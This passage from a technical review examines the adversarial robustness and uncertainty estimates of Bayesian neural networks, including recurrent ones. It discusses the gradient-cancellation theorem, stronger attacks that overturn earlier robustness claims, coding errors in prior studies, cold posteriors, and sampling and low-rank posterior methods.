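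The sizes of the effects do not carry over to recurrent networks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit with $n$ inputs, an attack shifts the output $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random noise does, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and 12 for an ECG5000 trace with 140 readings. Longer sequences give an attacker more readings to change, although the early ones may have little influence by the last step. The hidden state of an LSTM or GRU also stays between −1 and 1, which limits how far an attack can push it, although an LSTM's cell state is a running sum and can grow well beyond 1. Many of the image networks instead use ReLUs, whose output has no upper limit. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights at every step, which interferes with the main theoretical argument for robustness.

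### Gradients that cancel

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that averaging over the posterior removes the gradient an attacker needs. For example, suppose a model forecasts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two sensors that always gave the same reading during training, so the data fix the sum of the weights at 1 but not their difference. With independent $N(0,1)$ priors, the posterior weights are $0.5+d$ and $0.5-d$, where $d$ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.71.

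An attacker who raises the first reading by $\epsilon$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon$ changes a draw's forecast by $2d\epsilon$. For $d = 0.7$ that is $1.4\epsilon$, but the draw with $d = -0.7$ is equally likely and moves by $-1.4\epsilon$. The average forecast stays put, even though nearly every single draw is open to attack. (An ordinary penalty on large weights would also give 0.5 and 0.5, so in this simple case one could do without the posterior.)

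The general argument concerns very wide networks whose training and test inputs lie on a surface $\mathcal{M}$ with fewer dimensions than the input space. It has four steps.

1. If a network has zero loss everywhere on $\mathcal{M}$, the loss has no gradient along $\mathcal{M}$. Any gradient an attacker can use points away from the surface at right angles.
2. For any weights that fit the data, a wide enough network has other weights that fit equally well and have the opposite gradient at right angles to $\mathcal{M}$.
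3. These gradients cancel only if the posterior weights them equally. To prove that it does, Bortolussi and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with a known formula for its posterior. The posterior mean at $x$ is a weighted sum of the prior covariances $K(x, x_i)$ between $x$ and the training inputs $x_i$.
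4. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to $\mathcal{M}$. If the covariance depends on the inner product of its inputs, $K(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$, its slope in that direction is

$$g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because every training input lies in $\mathcal{M}$. A weighted sum of zeros is zero, so the averaged gradient vanishes.

The proof covers regression and classification with both fully connected and convolutional networks. Step 4 holds for any number of training points, but step 1 needs a nearly perfect fit. The proof also assumes the exact posterior and a flat $\mathcal{M}$ that passes through the origin. An input channel that is always zero satisfies the last condition, but one that is always 5 satisfies it only if the user subtracts the training mean. For curved surfaces, Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation, because with many covariance functions only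 nearby training points affect a prediction.

A zero gradient at the data points does not rule out adversarial examples nearby. If the loss for a change $\delta$ away from the surface is $50\delta^2$, its gradient at $\delta = 0$ is zero, yet a change of 0.3 raises the loss to 4.5. FGSM has no direction to follow if it starts at the data point, but an iterative attack that starts from $\delta = 0.01$, where the gradient is 1, can follow the gradient to increase the loss.

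### Where the cancellation breaks down

A Gaussian variational posterior violates the assumption of an exact posterior. Suppose half of the true posterior lies on weight settings with a slope of +1 and the other half on distant settings with a slope of −1. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ heavily penalises a Gaussian that puts probability in the gap between them, so training tends to settle on one group. The averaged slope is then close to +1 or −1 instead of zero. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that variational posteriors are also often too narrow, and the draws then behave much like one standard network.

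Coker and colleagues proved that very wide tanh networks with mean-field posteriors revert to their prior. These networks' gradient, averaged over weight draws, vanishes only because the average prediction is the same for every input. TRUST predicts with its mean weights instead of averaging over draws, so cancellation between draws can't protect it.

In a recurrent network, cancellation can fail even with the exact posterior. For example, suppose a very wide linear network reads $x_1$ and then $x_2$. Only the first reading passes through the recurrent weights, so the two readings' effects on the output have different prior variances, say 0.5 and 1. If the network is trained on constant series, $x_1 = x_2$, with the same constant as the target, the posterior mean divides the weight in proportion to the prior variances, giving a third to the first reading and two thirds to the second. An attacker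 who lowers $x_1$ by $\epsilon$ and raises $x_2$ by $\epsilon$ then shifts the average forecast by $\epsilon/3$, compared with zero in the two-sensor example.

The theorem's covariance treats all inputs alike, but a recurrent network's covariance depends on when each reading arrives. Cancellation should still work for a channel that is zero at every step, but we should not expect it for patterns across time, such as jagged changes added to a series that was always smooth.

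### Tests on sampled and variational posteriors

Bortolussi and colleagues first tested the theorem on inputs along a line in two dimensions. With 512 hidden units, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.013 using HMC draws from the posterior and 0.123 using standard training. With 16 units, the slopes were 0.056 and 0.434, so width helped both. HMC's advantage also depended on the assumed noise in the targets. Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the HMC slope for 512 units to 0.048.

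They then attacked MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 512 units, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The table gives clean accuracy and the percentage of test images on which each attack failed. PGD took 15 steps. The last column shows the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses a more elaborate optimisation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
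| Standard | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |

Networks with more exact posteriors were more robust, as the theorem suggests. The order was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, under PGD with changes of up to 0.05 (41.0, 58.1 and 63.9). Among more than 1,000 networks of different sizes and settings, the more accurate HMC networks also tended to be more robust to FGSM, while more accurate networks tended to be less robust under standard training and, less clearly, under Bayes by Backprop.

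These results have weaknesses. The HMC network is more robust but loses seven points of clean accuracy on MNIST. The attacks averaged the gradients of 50 separate draws, although using the loss of the averaged prediction usually gives a stronger attack. Bortolussi and colleagues also ran ZOO, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, and found it much less effective on the Bayesian networks. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the averaged output, so it also fails when gradients cancel. It can get around faulty gradient code, but it doesn't independently test whether adversarial examples exist.

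### Stronger attacks on the same methods

Feng and colleagues tested the claim of built-in robustness on four kinds of Bayesian network: those using HMC, Bayes by Backprop, dropout kept on at test time, and function-space variational inference (FSVI), which fits a distribution over the network's functions instead of its weights. The attacker knew the whole network and could draw from its posterior. Each PGD attack took 40 steps, with ten weight draws per step, and the final prediction averaged 100 draws.

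The table shows accuracy in per cent for a four-layer convolutional network. The largest change per pixel was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| FSVI | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
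| Standard | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

Under PGD, all five networks fail, and the standard one does marginally best. Under FGSM, the MNIST accuracies range from 2.6% to 41.9%, which makes FSVI appear robust and Bayes by Backprop vulnerable. A ranking based on single-step attacks may therefore mean very little. The same concern applies to TRUST, whose evidence comes from FGSM and a version of BIM that was hardly any stronger.

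A change of 0.3 is large, but Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference from standard training across a range of smaller changes. This conflicts with the large gaps that Bortolussi and colleagues report for changes of 0.1, though the networks and attacks differ. Feng and colleagues could use HMC only on a network of about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger networks with near-exact posteriors is still unknown.

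### Errors in earlier studies

Feng and colleagues also examined the code of earlier studies that claimed robustness. They found averaged gradients, zero gradients and a double softmax in Bortolussi and colleagues' code. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a certain prediction into a probability of 23%, and the loss stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however wrong the network is. After they corrected these errors, accuracy under PGD at 0.3 fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% for the HMC network, and from 93.8% to below 0.1% for Bayes by Backprop. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments that seemed to confirm the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

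A second study, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), added a training penalty intended to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its attack computed the gradient from a single random draw and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although the largest allowed change was below 1. Changing the attack to use normal steps, averaged predictions and one softmax reduced accuracy at a change of 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD and from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM. Step size can't explain the drop under FGSM, which takes only one step. BIM in the TRUST study also used too large a step size, 1.

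In the third case, Smith and Gal (2018) reported that dropout uncertainty could help detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. They included images with random noise for comparison, but their code clipped these to values between 0 and 1 although the pixels ranged up to 255. The noisy images therefore looked almost identical, and the network gave them very low epistemic uncertainty. The normalisation layers also used statistics from each test batch, which could reveal whether the batch was clean, noisy or attacked. After correcting these errors and a double softmax, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance.

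### Uncertainty under weak and strong attacks

Other evidence does show uncertainty rising under attack. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, used FGSM to attack four Bayesian classifiers of MNIST digits. The classifiers used Bayes by Backprop, dropout, a variational posterior with correlated weights, and probabilistic backpropagation, an earlier moment-propagation method. The attack used the loss of the average prediction over 100 draws, which avoided one of the common errors.

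The three measures of uncertainty were the entropy of the averaged prediction, the share of draws that disagree with the most common class, and the mutual information between weights and prediction. Mutual information, which measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual draws. All three measures rose with the strength of the attack, while accuracy fell quickly. They rose in much the same way under Gaussian noise, although most of the networks lost accuracy more slowly. High uncertainty could therefore result from either an attack or a bad sensor.

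Probabilistic backpropagation reacted sharply to tiny changes in real digits but made highly confident predictions on some images of pure noise whose pixels had the same mean and variance as the training data. This is a concern for TRUST, which also propagates moments, although Rawat and colleagues found odd behaviour on such images in the other networks too.

Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that uncertainty rises under attack only if the attack is weak. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives the average over all discard rates on MNIST. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst possible 12.5. FSVI slightly exceeds 87.5 because it still classifies some attacked images correctly. PGD+ is the version of the PGD attack designed to lower the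 uncertainty as well.

| Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| FSVI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |

Uncertainty works well for detecting FGSM attacks. Under PGD, however, the three approximate methods give lower uncertainty for attacked images than for clean ones, even though ordinary PGD is not designed to lower uncertainty.

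To see why, suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on a clean image, so the entropy is 0.056 nats. A weak attack may lower the probability to 0.5, where the entropy peaks at 0.69. A stronger attack lowers it to 0.01, and the entropy returns to 0.056. An attack that maximises the loss therefore produces a confident mistake if it is strong enough. The variance of a class probability follows the same pattern, so TRUST's classifiers may have shown rising variance because the attacks stopped before the classifiers became confident in the wrong class. The variance of a forecast has no such upper limit, so this explanation doesn't apply to the weather and power networks.

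HMC stayed above chance on MNIST, scoring 60.2 under the strongest attack, so a more exact posterior seems to help with detection. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 41.3 under PGD+, better than the other methods' 24 to 29 but worse than discarding images at random.

An attacker can also hide unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues mixed digit images with clothing images and altered only the clothing images to make a digit classifier less uncertain about them. The score for Bayes by Backprop dropped from 83.9 to 18.0, and the detector discarded genuine digits first. The score for HMC fell to 47.2. A similar attack on a monitoring system could make a failing machine's record look routine while the system sends normal records for inspection.

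### Moment propagation in image networks

The group behind TRUST has also applied moment propagation to images. *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Carannante, Dera and colleagues, 2021) replaces the Taylor rule for activation functions with sampling. The method draws 1,000 samples from the Gaussian input to each activation function, passes them through the function, and computes the mean and covariance of the outputs. Unlike the Taylor rule, this lets the variance affect the prediction.

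They compared the two rules with Bayes by Backprop and standard training on MNIST, using a small network with one convolutional layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Disturbance | Ensemble propagation | Taylor propagation | Bayes by Backprop | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 95 | 94 | 86 | 79 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | 86 | 85 | 76 | 70 |
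| Targeted FGSM, 0.1 | 95 | 95 | 91 | 58 |
| Targeted FGSM, 0.2 | 83 | 81 | 45 | 14 |

A noise variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.32, so the noise is about three times as large per pixel as the weaker attack. At that level, ensemble propagation keeps 16 points more accuracy than standard training, and Taylor propagation keeps 15 points more. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the mean weights that training found, as with TRUST. Carannante and colleagues similarly explain that variance information during training leads to more robust weights.

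The attack results are less informative because all the attacks were targeted, aiming to make the network output the digit 3. About a tenth of the test images are threes and stay correct when the attack succeeds, so the standard network's 14% accuracy means that the attack almost completely defeated it. The 83% for ensemble propagation means only that the attack seldom produced a 3. In the TRUST study, an LSTM had 84% accuracy under a targeted attack but 2% under an untargeted one.

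The reported uncertainties also need care. In one example, an attack makes the network read a 2 as a 3, and the variance for the predicted class rises from 0.001 to 6.8. The increase is a clear warning, but 6.8 is impossible because the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25. The value comes from the Taylor rule that Carannante and colleagues still use for the softmax, and it is hard to reconcile with their description of the variance as calibrated.

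In *PremiUm-CNN*, Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2021) replace the random samples with a few points chosen to have the right mean and covariance. They report similar gains on radar images and brain scans. A targeted attack on the scans lowered the overlap score for the whole tumour from 0.78 to 0.43 with the standard network, but only from 0.81 to 0.77 with Taylor propagation. They also claim that the predictive variance rises quickly with noise and attacks and can help distinguish the two, contrary to what Rawat and colleagues found for other Bayesian networks.

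A later method from the same line of work drops the Gaussian assumption. Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2024), in *BaSIS-Net*, represent the posterior by a set of weighted samples, or particles:

$$\hat p(W|D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\,\delta(W - W_i).$$

Each particle $W_i$ is a possible setting of the weights, and $u_i$ corrects for having drawn it from a convenient distribution instead of the true posterior. Training updates the particles as new data arrive, a technique borrowed from tracking moving objects. The particles could represent the two distant groups of weights that a single Gaussian misses, which might restore some of the cancellation in the theorem. But the number of particles needed grows quickly with the number of weights, so Carannante and colleagues use several particle filters and a special update model to limit that number.

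They report greater robustness to noise and attacks, and they propose testing uncertainty estimates by checking whether uncertainty rises steadily with the strength of the disturbance. This is a reasonable minimum requirement for random noise. For attacks, the result depends on the attack method, since Bayes by Backprop could do well under FGSM and badly under PGD.

### Attacks made on a different network

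Some studies compute adversarial images on one network and test them on another. For some of their comparisons, Rawat and colleagues used images made on a separate standard network, so that every Bayesian network was tested on the same inputs. This test is realistic if the attacker has no access to the system, but it is weak evidence of worst-case robustness, because the images were made to exploit another network's weaknesses.

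In the *PremiUm-CNN* experiments, Dera and colleagues attacked their networks directly and also with images made on a standard network of the same design. Comparing the results gives an estimate of the difference between the two attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest attack strength.

| Network | FGSM, direct | FGSM, borrowed | PGD, direct | PGD, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
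| Chosen points | 71.1 | 88.8 | 70.5 | 88.6 |
| Taylor | 70.6 | 89.1 | 69.7 | 88.5 |
| Taylor, residual network | 79.1 | 79.0 | 69.8 | 79.3 |
| Standard residual network | 47.5 | – | 13.8 | – |

The network with chosen points has a clean accuracy of 91.7%. Direct PGD lowers it by 21 points and borrowed PGD by only 3, so the borrowed attack causes about one-seventh as many extra errors. For the residual network under FGSM, direct and borrowed attacks have the same effect.

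The direct attacks may also be too weak. Switching from FGSM to PGD lowers the accuracy of the standard residual network by 34 points, but that of the first two networks by less than one point each. Dera and colleagues' PGD attack used a step size of 1 when the largest allowed change was about 0.03, the same fault as in the TRUST study. For the Taylor version, as for TRUST, borrowed attacks could be a much better test if they came from an ordinary network with the same mean weights.

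### Adversarial training with a weight posterior

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed afresh at every update, is the only defence whose robustness against attacks of the usual strength has stood up over time, according to Feng and colleagues. One can combine it with a variational posterior by replacing each training input in the ELBO with an attacked one:

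$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y\,|\,x+\delta^*, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)],$$

where $\delta^*$ is the most harmful change the attack can find within the allowed size. Liu and colleagues (2018) did this in a method called Adv-BNN, in the hope that random weights would make adversarial training more effective.

The added benefit of the posterior is uncertain. Zimmermann (2019) attacked Adv-BNN with gradients averaged over weight draws, and much of the claimed robustness disappeared. Feng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the remaining robustness comes from anything other than adversarial training. Uchendu and colleagues (2021) found small improvements from a similar combination of adversarial training and a Bayesian network. Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that such training can make the posterior collapse onto a single mode, so that its draws hardly differ, and proposed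 adding a term to the objective to prevent this.

The combination requires a lot of computation. With ten attack steps, each update needs 11 gradient computations instead of one, and averaging the attack over ten weight draws raises this to 101. Adversarial training of a standard network also needs 11, so attacking the posterior properly multiplies the computation by about nine.

Training on the changed inputs also means that the fitted distribution no longer approximates the posterior given the observed data, and its width depends on the attack strength that the user chose. The predictive variance might still be a useful warning, but that would have to be tested, and Feng and colleagues note that this work has evaluated only accuracy under attack. The test is important because the adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it was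 wrong.

Wicker and colleagues (2021) instead used certified training, changing the variational objective to favour weights whose robustness can be proved. A valid proof covers every input change up to a given size, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. But Feng and colleagues point out that such guarantees hold only for much smaller changes than the usual attacks make, and they object that the changed objective no longer approximates the posterior. The ordinary attack tests in Wicker and colleagues' study also had familiar errors. An HMC network kept 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the original code, but Feng and colleagues would expect about 6% after correction.

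For recurrent networks, simple proof methods become less useful as sequences get longer. One such method calculates a range of possible values for each unit and carries these ranges from step to step. If a layer has 100 units and its recurrent weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, each step can widen the ranges fivefold. A range of 0.001 can then grow to cover all values from −1 to 1 within five steps, at which point the method guarantees nothing. Training can prevent this by limiting the sum of the magnitudes of each unit's recurrent weights to, say, 0.9. But in a simple recurrent network, this also reduces the influence of any reading to at most 12% of its original size after 20 steps, so the network loses much of its long-term memory.

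## Comparisons with more exact posteriors, ensembles and interval methods

The weaknesses described so far could come from Bayesian averaging itself or from the independent Gaussians that usually approximate the true posterior. Separating the two requires a network whose posterior can be computed nearly exactly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) computes such posteriors for several networks, including one with an LSTM.

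### A near-exact posterior for an LSTM

"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the weights of a network that combined convolutional layers with an LSTM and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each new HMC sample starts from the current weights with a random momentum and follows the gradient of the log posterior through many small steps. A final test accepts or rejects the result to correct for numerical error. One sample took 24,836 steps, each of which needed a gradient over the entire training set. Three chains produced 1,200 samples and required about 30 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for standard training.

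No test can prove that such chains have converged. But for 98% of the predicted probabilities on IMDB, the values within a single chain varied nearly as much as the values pooled from all three chains, so the chains were probably not stuck in separate regions with different predictions.

On the film reviews, HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than standard training, mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. All the methods were similarly calibrated. In a shorter run of 80 samples, HMC reached 86.6% accuracy, with an average gap of 2.9 points between confidence and accuracy. On clean text, the exact posterior therefore does better than its Gaussian approximation, but the margin may be somewhat inflated because Izmailov and colleagues tuned the prior variance for HMC, to 1/40, and used an untuned 1/5 for the mean-field network.

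For most weights, the standard deviation of the posterior samples was also close to the prior's, which means the data determined little about these weights individually. The network has many more weights than training reviews, so the data can constrain only certain combinations of weights, which independent Gaussians represent poorly.

Exact figures are available for a second network, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs. In the table below, agreement is the percentage of clean test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. For HMC, agreement is between one chain and the other two. The last column averages over 16 kinds of corruption at all strengths. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampling method that uses minibatches and needs less computation than HMC.

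| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Standard | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The ensemble agrees with the exact posterior more often than the mean-field network does, although many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian. On clean images, the methods that agree more with HMC are also more accurate. On corrupted images, HMC's accuracy drops to that of standard training, and all three approximations are more accurate than HMC.

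The Gaussian approximation therefore causes some of the lost accuracy on clean data, but not the fragility under corruption, which is worse in the exact posterior. In a separate paper on covariate shift, the same group traced that fragility to weights that the training data do not determine. All these corruption results are for photographs, so the size of the effect in an LSTM is unknown.

### Posteriors that predict better when narrowed

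A second finding casts doubt on the exact posterior even for clean data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the posterior to a power,

$$p_T(w|D) \propto \big(p(D|w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T=1$. A lower temperature concentrates the distribution around its peaks, and at $T=0$ only the most probable weights remain. For an LSTM model of the same film reviews, predictions were best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2, which amounts to counting every review 5 to 100 times. At $T=1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network with standard training. This is the cold-posterior effect.

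Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test on the same LSTM architecture with HMC, at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and got the opposite result. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T=1$, and lower temperatures slightly improved only calibration. Wenzel and colleagues had used a different sampler that estimated gradients from minibatches, which introduces errors, though their diagnostics suggested that the simulation was accurate.

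For image networks, Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in the code of Wenzel and colleagues. Augmentation gives the network more information than the likelihood accounts for, so counting each image several times is arguably reasonable. Augmentation is a less obvious explanation for the effect on film reviews.

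Other explanations concern the model or the data. One is curation, since a dataset that keeps only examples on which the human labellers agreed has less noisy labels than the likelihood assumes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, augmentation and the prior, each on its own. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior can help only if the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, fits the data less well than the model could. Several causes could produce such underfitting, so these accounts are compatible.

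### What a small KL weight does to the uncertainty

Variational methods can make a similar change by multiplying the KL term by $\lambda < 1$, which is like counting the data $1/\lambda$ times with an unchanged prior. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier studies that used values of $\lambda$ from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$.

The effect on the weights follows from the balance between the data and the KL term in Bayes by Backprop. With a prior of $N(0,1)$, that balance was $1/\sigma^2 = 1 + BC\,h$, where $BC\,h$ measures how strongly the data determine the weight. A KL weight changes it to

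$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{BC\,h}{\lambda},$$

whereas lowering the temperature of the whole posterior gives $1/\sigma^2 = (1 + BC\,h)/T$. The table shows the resulting standard deviations for a weight with $BC\,h = 99$ and for one that the data leave undetermined, with $BC\,h = 0$.

| $\lambda$ or $T$ | Determined weight, either method | Undetermined weight, KL weight $\lambda$ | Undetermined weight, temperature $T$ |
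|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.10 |

A KL weight of $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces the variance of weights determined by the data to about 1% of its Bayesian value, and reduces the epistemic variance they contribute by about the same factor. In theory, undetermined weights keep the width of the prior, but a small $\lambda$ pulls them towards it so weakly that in practice they may stay near their initial width.

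The undetermined weights matter most when the inputs are noisy. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made their HMC networks much more robust to noise in the test inputs. This fits the last column, because weights on idle inputs pass on less noise when their distributions are narrower. At $T=0.01$, noise on an idle input causes only about 1% as much disagreement between weight draws as at $T=1$, which makes the network steadier but its variance less useful as a warning of noise.

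TRUST averages its fit term over the training sequences, so its KL weights, between 0.0001 and 0.01, do not necessarily give a cold posterior. With 500 sequences, a weight of 0.0001 counts the data 20 times, but with 20,000 sequences, a weight of 0.01 multiplies the ordinary KL term by 200. Even a low weight does not shrink TRUST's variance towards zero, because the loss ties the variance to the squared errors.

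Toure and Stephens advise starting with a KL weight of one divided by the number of training examples or minibatches, depending on the implementation, and then adjusting it on validation data. They note that a larger weight may improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsen results on familiar ones. Tuning the weight for accuracy on clean data may therefore produce a value too small to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably.

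### Sampling a recurrent network with minibatches

HMC is far too expensive for most recurrent networks. Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, used SGLD, which turns standard training into a sampler by adding noise to every update:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \tilde f_{t-1} + \sqrt{2\eta_t}\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim N(0, I).$$

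Here $\tilde f$ is the minibatch estimate of the gradient of the negative log posterior and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The added noise keeps the weights moving around the posterior instead of settling at a peak. After an initial period, one saves the weights at regular intervals and averages the predictions of the saved networks. The method does not restrict the approximate posterior to a Gaussian, but minibatch noise and finite step sizes make the samples inexact.

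The table gives test perplexities on the Penn Treebank for two-layer LSTMs of three sizes. The SGLD rows average 72 saved networks.

| Training | 200 units | 650 units | 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 113.5 | 123.1 | 127.7 |
| SGLD | 108.6 | 121.2 | 131.4 |
| Standard with dropout | 117.9 | 84.6 | 80.9 |
| SGLD with dropout | 125.4 | 82.7 | 78.9 |

SGLD helps the smallest network, but dropout matters much more in the larger ones. With 650 units, SGLD alone gives a much higher perplexity than the 75.5 that Fortunato and colleagues reached with Bayes by Backprop, although the two groups' implementations differ. SGLD thus predicted worse than independent Gaussians, despite restricting the posterior less. The cause could be inexact sampling or a poor posterior under the chosen prior, and these perplexities don't show which.

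Gan and colleagues tested gradient noise and averaging separately to find the source of the small network's gain. Standard training gave a perplexity of 120.5. Gradient noise without averaging made it slightly worse (122.1), averaging networks saved during standard training improved it to 114.9, and combining the two improved it to 109.4. Averaging helped more here than in Fortunato and colleagues' network, where draws from the fitted Gaussian gave no significant gain over the mean weights. Networks saved at different points of a long run probably differ in more useful ways than draws around a single mean.

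Gan and colleagues examined uncertainty only through examples. Their classifier put two ambiguous questions in the wrong category, and its probabilities for those questions had a high standard deviation across 20 saved networks. They left a more rigorous use of the uncertainty to future work. In an image-captioning task, their method took 1.6 times as long to train as standard training with dropout, and 5.4 times as long to test.

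### Correlated weights from thin matrices

The low-rank posterior of Toure and Stephens lies between independent Gaussians and full sampling. They write each $m \times n$ weight matrix as $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns, and give every entry of $A$ and $B$ its own Gaussian. This takes $r(m+n)$ means and standard deviations instead of $mn$ of each. For a 64 by 256 recurrent matrix with rank 14, that is 4,480 of each instead of 16,384.

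The weights in $W$ are now correlated because they share factors. With $r=1$, two weights $a_1b$ and $a_2b$ have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_1b,\,a_2b) = \mathbb{E}[a_1]\,\mathbb{E}[a_2]\,\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

If the means of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 0.5 and 0.4 and the variance of $b$ is 0.04, the covariance is 0.008, whereas in Bayes by Backprop it is always zero. With a nonzero covariance, the predictive variance can depend on the pattern of an input as well as on the size of its elements.

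Toure and Stephens tested this on their LSTM for air pollution in Beijing. They used records from Guangzhou, which has a subtropical climate, as unfamiliar inputs. The detection score is the probability that a random Guangzhou record has higher uncertainty than a random Beijing one, so 0.5 is chance. Each result is the average of four training runs.

| Network | Mean absolute error | Share of values inside the interval | Detection score | Parameters |
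|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 10.55 | 78.8% | 0.492 | 132,000 |
| Low-rank posterior | 10.63 | 79.0% | 0.710 | 47,000 |
| Ensemble of five | 10.45 | 31.0% | 0.730 | 330,000 |

The three networks are about equally accurate, but Bayes by Backprop, which uses independent Gaussians, gives uncertainty that doesn't reveal when a record comes from another city. The low-rank posterior reveals this nearly as well as the ensemble, with a seventh of the parameters. This is the best evidence here that, for an LSTM, the approximation to the posterior can determine whether the uncertainty responds to unfamiliar inputs. However, the unfamiliar inputs in this test came from a different climate, which is not the same as sensor noise or inputs chosen by an attacker.

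The ensemble's intervals are much too narrow. If they are nominal 95% intervals and the errors are roughly Gaussian, the ensemble's standard deviation is only about a fifth of what it should be, while the two Bayesian networks' standard deviations are about two-thirds of what they should be. A likely reason for the ensemble's narrow intervals is that five networks can make very similar forecasts even when the pollution remains unpredictable. High coverage does not guarantee useful intervals. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited late in standard training, covered 97.3% of the values, but its intervals averaged 87 in width, compared with a typical error of 10.5, and its detection score was only 0.585.

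Toure and Stephens also checked whether high variance identifies inaccurate forecasts, which most noise studies don't do. When they discarded the most uncertain 20% of forecasts, the low-rank network's mean error fell by 17.4%, the largest reduction of all the methods. Some of this reduction may be due to scale, because high pollution is probably harder to forecast and large inputs raise the variance anyway.

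Ensembling and low-rank posteriors can be combined. On a sentiment task with a transformer, an ensemble of five low-rank networks was much better calibrated and much better at detection than a single one.

### Intervals from deleted data

Some methods produce uncertainty intervals without a distribution over the weights. In *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) use the jackknife, a standard statistical tool, to estimate how much a forecast would change if part of the training data were missing. Because neighbouring readings in a time series are correlated, they delete blocks of consecutive readings instead of single ones.

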